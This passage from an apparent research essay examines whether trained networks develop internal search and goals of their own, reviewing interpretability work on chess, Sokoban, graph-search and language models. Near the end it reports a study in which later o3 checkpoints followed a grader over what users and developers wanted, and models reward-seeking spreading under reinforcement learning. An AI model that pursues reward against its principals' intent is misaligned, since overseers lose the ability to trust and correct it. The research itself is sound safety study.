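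Copying the flaw on familiar kinds of puzzle would be unsurprising, because training directly rewards it. The network's loss at that token would be about 2.3 if it gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.1, but about 0.1 if it gave it a probability of 0.9, so training would tend to suppress any preference for the right digit. Cases that the training data doesn't cover would be more informative. For example, researchers could remove every training puzzle in which the flaw causes an error in one of the bottom three boxes, then test the network on exactly those puzzles.

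| In the six boxes where training showed the flaw | In the three boxes where it did not | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the flaw | Copies the flaw | A general model of how this solver works |
| Copies the flaw | Avoids the flaw | Separate rules for different boxes, or a preference for valid moves where imitation gives no guidance |
| Avoids the flaw | Avoids the flaw | Failure to learn the flaw, or an objective that conflicts with imitation |

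The first result would count most clearly against premise 6 for this network, because it would mean the network had learned what the solver does, including its mistakes, and applied this even where no training example required the mistake. The second result is plausible even if the network has no goal. The duplicated naked-single detectors in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network suggest that a network could learn the flaw separately for each cell and never learn it for the bottom boxes.

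If the network avoided the flaw everywhere, researchers would need to test whether it could predict the solver's mistake. They could train a linear probe to read the solver's next digit from the network's activations in cases where the network writes a different digit. If the probe succeeded on new puzzles, and changing the activations along its direction changed other predictions about the solver, the network would be representing the mistake without making it. Researchers could also intervene to make the 6 appear to break a rule. If the network then switched to another valid digit, and did the same in puzzles with altered rules, it would be choosing its moves by whether they lead to a solution.

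That combination would be strong evidence that the network has its own objective, because the training loss penalises it at every flawed step. But because the loss directly rewards copying, a small network trained on these traces would more likely learn to make the solver's mistakes.

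## How far puzzle results carry over to large models

Even a clear result from the flawed-solver test would be about a small network trained on one puzzle. The argument for inner optimizers is about large models, which differ from the puzzle networks in ways that could make internal search more or less likely. Researchers have also looked for planning in other networks, including a chess engine, a Sokoban player and two language models, and their results help show which differences matter.

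### Five differences

A Sudoku grid or a SAT formula specifies its problem completely, and checking a solution is easy. These are good conditions for learning to search, because a search needs a reliable way to reject alternatives. Someone planning a career or a novel has no such test, and a text about the plan rarely states all the constraints. If networks did not learn internal search even on puzzles, we would have less reason to expect it from training on ordinary text. But exact rules also make shortcuts work well, particularly in Sudoku, where a few kinds of deduction solve most grids. Finding no search in a network trained on hard SAT formulas is therefore more informative than finding none in a network trained on Sudoku.

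Full solver traces contain every guess and dead end, whereas most human writing leaves out the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, seldom mentions the approaches that failed. A model that doesn't reconstruct some of that work in its activations will have a higher loss when predicting the next line. Internal search would therefore be more useful to a large language model than to a network trained on full traces, and puzzle results may understate how strongly training favors it. But a useful procedure can still be too hard to learn, as Shah and colleagues found when they trained a network to give Sudoku digits in reading order.

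This second difference is also shrinking. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train models on written reasoning. He adds that it is unclear whether any "true base model" with minimal ability to reason in text still exists. So large models learn partly from something like solver traces, which lets them search in writing instead of internally.

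Large models handle many tasks, which favours general methods. A Sudoku network needs only one set of rules, but a language model has to predict text about travel, chess, law and many other subjects. A planning procedure that worked for all of them could replace many separate rules. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a toy model. Puzzle results are therefore weak evidence against general search in large models. However, much of the variety in text calls for knowledge rather than planning, and search cannot supply facts such as the name of a river.

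Greater size could make internal search either more or less likely. A network with more layers can run a longer search in one pass, so the Sudoku networks may be too shallow for some searches that a deeper model could carry out. But a network with more parameters can also store more heuristics, and a large model may store enough of them that it never needs to search.

Most of the puzzle networks learn only by prediction, whereas developers train large models further by reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's slides, this stage now uses more computation than pretraining on balance, and covers about a million environments (tasks in which the model acts and receives a score). Rewarding success favours any internal procedure that succeeds more often, even one that makes the model less like the people or programs it first learned to predict. Results from networks that only imitate traces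 may therefore be weak evidence about a large part of modern training.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. The network also plays well alone, with a Lichess rating above 2600, although it makes only one forward pass per position. It is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers future moves within that pass.

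An earlier version of Leela ran a tree search on each training position, and the new network learned to predict how often the search had explored each possible move. Because its training data included the result of the search but none of the steps, Leela is a better test of premise 2, that accurate prediction requires computing what the search computes, than a network trained on full traces.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each has one winning line. In their main example, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. A player who looks ahead will choose the knight's move because it leads to this checkmate.

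The researchers found that Leela's choice of first move depends heavily on the square where the third move will land. They replaced the activations on that square with activations from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

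They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

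This is good evidence of look-ahead, since the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It is not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and reported that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. That comes closer to internal search, although the behaviour varies greatly with the position.

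The choice of puzzles limits how far the result extends, even within chess. Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple rules were likely to fail, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles they selected, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square.

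In an online exchange about the study, a critic argued that Leela had not learned a search algorithm. The critic reasoned that search needs less stored knowledge than pattern recognition, so a network that discovered a search algorithm should at some point start to discard much of what it had memorised, and doubted that this had happened. One of the study's authors agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but saw no sharp turning point between a lookup table and a search without heuristics.

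The critic also proposed training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. This would test premise 5, because look-ahead that accepted new goals should adapt quickly, while patterns from competitive play would help little. The author expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly through something closer to pattern recognition, so faster learning alone would not settle the disagreement.

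### When the network finds the move and rejects it

Look-ahead in Leela doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which passes an earlier layer's activations through the output stage to see which move the network favours at that point. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network output a different one. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, so these reversals are common.

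Future moves affected Leela's computation in the failed puzzles much as in the solved ones. The difference arose in the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe play. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers changed the activations to counteract this preference, Leela recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

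Leela did not learn these mistakes from the tree search it imitates. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's own estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so in those cases it had computed the information needed for a good prediction but still made a bad one.

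Leela's late layers improve its play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the last three layers raised the rating from 1,117 to 2,268. A preference for safe moves may well help in most positions and fail in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins. Either way, look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's move. This counts against premise 6, because a model that consistently used its look-ahead to pursue a win would not pass over a checkmate it had found.

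### Planning in Sokoban

There is stronger evidence of search from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned by reinforcement, not by imitating another player's moves. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

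Bush and colleagues counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. To test whether the network formed plans, they trained linear probes on its activations to predict whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

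The routes changed as the network computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the network began with a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Its plans became more accurate over those rounds.

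To test whether the network acts on its plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers changed the activations to represent the long route instead, and counted how often it solved the level that way:

| What the researchers redirected, in the last layer | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
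| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues compare the network's method to a bidirectional search that extends many routes in parallel. Their evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker than the rest because it consists mainly of individual examples. Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis of a similar network supports the same general account. Both studies provide much better evidence for premise 4 than the Sudoku circuits do.

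The Sokoban results provide little evidence that learning to predict leads to search, because the network was rewarded for solving levels. They also don't show general-purpose search. The network could handle some levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared during play, but these were all Sokoban levels. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a similar network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They report such signs in a Sokoban network without recurrence too, so recurrence may make planning easier to learn without being essential. It is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

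### Graph search from prediction alone

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether transformers trained on prediction can learn to search internally without search traces to imitate. Each model received a list of one-way connections between nodes, a start node and a goal node, and had one forward pass to predict the next node on a path to the goal. The training labels came from correct paths.

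A problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, which is roughly how many steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs usually had a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them failed when it had to look further. A six-layer network solved new problems almost perfectly after training on a set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple heuristics did not help.

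Saparov and colleagues traced how information moved through the network and found a method they call path merging. The network stores, for each node, a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. If node 1 leads to node 3 and node 3 leads to node 5, a later layer can combine these facts and record that node 1 leads to node 5. Since each set can double in size at every layer, k layers could in principle cover paths of up to

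2ᵏ steps

or 64 steps for six layers. The trained networks did not always merge the largest available sets. One that had trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also worked for 13 and 14, but no further.

This is internal search, because the network computes where the alternatives lead and chooses one that leads to the goal. The start and goal are part of the input, so the same procedure can pursue different goals within its own kind of problem, like the route finder in Wentworth's definition. Similar training worked when the researchers expressed each connection as an if-then sentence, which turned the task into finding a proof in a simple logic. Training on prediction can therefore produce a reusable search, at least in a small and carefully controlled setting.

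The method wouldn't work for SAT in the same form, because path merging needs a token for every node, and the nodes of a SAT search are partial assignments. Each variable can be true, false or unassigned, so a formula with n variables has 3ⁿ partial assignments, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. A network would have to generate the relevant ones itself.

The need for special training data is evidence against a simple version of premise 3. Models trained on prediction learned a general procedure when the data made shortcuts useless, but not when most examples were easy. Internet text contains many easy predictions and many misleading correlations, so a model may first learn heuristics that work most of the time. It may still learn to search later if enough of the remaining loss comes from cases where those heuristics fail.

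Making the networks larger did not solve the problem. For a network with eight layers, the chance that training succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to find the correct one. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to predict the steps of depth-first search. This required fewer layers, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they had no overall advantage.

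These networks were tiny compared with language models, and some experiments used a vector of only 16 numbers per token. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search, and that gradually increasing the difficulty during training might help. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that the type of graph matters too, in a setup that spreads the connections over separate training examples instead of listing them in the prompt. The scaling result is therefore a reason not to assume that making a model larger will teach it to search, but it does not set a limit for the language models of late 2026.

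### Planning and revision in language models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the model often represented possible final words for the second line before it began to write that line. After a first line ending in "grab it", it represented both "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead, so the planned word affected the words before it.

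This finding matters for premise 4 because nobody designed the task to elicit planning, and the model had two candidate endings available at once. But representing two rhymes is only a small part of search, and the experiment does not establish that the model worked out a line for each ending and compared the results. Anthropic had also trained the model further after pretraining, so it is not certain that the planning came from text prediction, although planning would clearly help a model predict the rhyming verse in its pretraining data.

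In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) make a stronger claim about Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that learned by predicting text. Unlike an ordinary transformer, Huginn can run a block of four layers many times before it emits a token. Researchers can apply the output stage to the activations after every round to follow how the model's highest-ranked answer changes.

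Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran the block 30 times. The probability was usually spread over the options at first, and then one option took the lead. In 32% of cases, a different option later replaced a leader that had lasted at least three rounds. Asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question.

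"Backtracking" is a loose term for this, since Huginn may not be undoing a guess. It might be gathering evidence for all four answers at once, with superficial associations taking effect before more relevant knowledge. Its leading answer would then change without the model having explored a branch or returned from one. Showing that Huginn searches would require evidence that it derives consequences from an answer and rejects the answer because of them.

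The reported benefit is also hard to interpret. Cui and Ye give 34% higher accuracy for cases with a reversal, but the new answer was correct in only 52% of reversals. Accuracy in the other cases was about 39% if the 34% is a relative gain, or 18% if it means percentage points, and 18% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reversals caused the gain, because questions that produce reversals may differ from the others.

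One experiment does support adaptive computation in Huginn. When Cui and Ye replaced plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones, the model's probabilities settled sooner. They describe this as a 54% reduction in the exploration phase, but their detailed result is that questions with plausible wrong answers took 54% more steps, which means the easier ones took about 35% fewer. Huginn evidently keeps changing its answer for longer when the options are harder to separate, but several mechanisms other than search could also explain this.

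The five networks differ in both training and the kind of planning that researchers have found:

| Network | Training | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | Imitation of a tree search's results | Look-ahead, with some evidence of several lines of play |
| Sokoban network | Reinforcement learning | Search within one game |
| Graph transformer | Prediction of the next node on a correct path | Search that accepts different starts and goals |
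| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text prediction followed by further training | Look-ahead to the end of a line |
| Huginn | Text prediction | Revision of an answer, with search uncertain |

None of these results demonstrates general-purpose search. The clearest cases come from networks that work on a single kind of problem, receive a complete description of each one, and can process many parts of it in parallel. Language models have to find the relevant constraints in text or supply them from memory.

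A language model's score on Sudoku or SAT without tools would not by itself show whether the model searches internally, because a model that can write thousands of tokens before answering could carry out DPLL in its text. To test internal search, researchers would have to prevent written reasoning and use new formulas that require several nested guesses. They could then measure how accuracy changes with the depth of nesting and compare it with accuracy on equally long formulas that need only deduction. The test would have to use current models, because failures from 2024 or 2025 are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026.

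### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning could strengthen a search ability that prediction had produced only weakly. An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens. Let z be 1 when a model uses internal search on a problem and 0 when it does not. For a fixed set of possible computations, the change in the average of z after an update is

Δz̄ = Cov(π′/π, z)

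where π is the probability of a computation before the update, π′ is its probability afterwards, and the covariance is taken under the old probabilities. Search becomes more common if the update tends to increase the probability of computations that use it. The reward does not have to mention search.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this account with a simple simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, while a separate trait was correlated with quality to varying degrees. The trait spread when it usually accompanied good actions and declined when it usually accompanied bad ones, so reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that isn't itself rewarded.

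Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model searches on 10% of its attempts and solves 90% of those, but solves only 50% when it uses shortcuts. If each round of training reproduces the successful attempts in proportion to their number, the odds of search are multiplied by

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

in every round. Search rises from 10% of attempts to about 17% after one round and 68% after five. Trace imitation has no such feedback, because its loss does not depend on success. If shortcuts succeeded more often than search, the same process would make search disappear.

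*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, with the same total computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten environments, a shortcut that works in only one environment is reinforced in 100 rounds. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced in only one round. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward. Even when such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

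This is a better argument for premises 5 and 6 than ordinary trace imitation provides. Variety favours procedures that transfer between tasks, and seeking reward would be a different objective from predicting text. But a strategy can transfer without being a search, as rechecking the instructions does, and a model could learn habits that please graders without comparing plans.

Evidence about reward-seeking in language models is mixed. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Because the two models were trained differently,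 the negative result does not refute the first one, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce reward-seeking.

### How much a puzzle result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. Let H be the hypothesis that training large models on prediction tends to produce general-purpose internal search, and let E be the result of a puzzle experiment. The updated probability of H is

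P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Assume even odds at the start, so P(H) is 0.5. The other probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates from the experiments:

| Result in small puzzle networks | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Updated belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| General search | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |

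Finding shortcuts in a small network barely changes the belief that large models learn general search, because shortcuts are likely whether or not they do. Even if large models learn general search, a small network trained on one kind of puzzle may have neither the capacity nor the need for it. Finding general search in the small network would raise the belief much more, because that result, though unlikely either way, is four times as likely if large models learn general search than if they don't.

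The asymmetry does not bias the experiment towards H. With these numbers, there is an 87.5% chance of finding shortcuts, which would lower the belief in H by about four percentage points, and a 12.5% chance of not finding them, which would raise it by thirty. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

A better experiment could make a negative result more informative. Suppose researchers trained a large network on hundreds of kinds of constraint problems, removed the easy shortcuts from the data, and then tested it on a new kind. This setup would give more reason to expect general search if H were true. If the probability of finding shortcuts anyway were 0.4 under H and 0.9 otherwise, finding them would lower belief in H from 50% to 31%. Saparov and colleagues' comparison of training sets supports this kind of design, since their networks learned to search only when the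 training data favored it.

Ten independent findings of shortcuts, with the original probabilities, would lower the belief to about 15%. Finding shortcuts in ten small Sudoku networks would lower it less, because the networks are not independent tests of what happens in large models. They share the same rules and have similar sizes and training, so a single limitation could explain all ten results.

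The strength of a positive finding depends on how reliably the methods used can identify search. Suppose that researchers always recognise general search, but also report it in 20% of networks that have only shortcuts. The probability of a positive report would be 0.36 if H were true and 0.24 if it were false, and the updated probability of H would be 60% instead of 80%. Cui and Ye's reversals illustrate the problem, because behaviour that looks like backtracking can have a simpler cause. Showing that altering a network's plan changes its action, as in Sokoban, reduces the risk of a false positive.

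The hypothesis also does not imply an inner optimizer with a goal of its own. Suppose a model with general search has a 30% chance of using it for such a goal, and that a puzzle result does not change this chance. A puzzle result showing general search would then raise the probability that the model has general search and uses it for such a goal from 15% to 24%, while a result showing shortcuts would lower it to about 14%. To change the 30% itself, researchers would need evidence about what the model uses its search for, such as results from the flawed-solver test.
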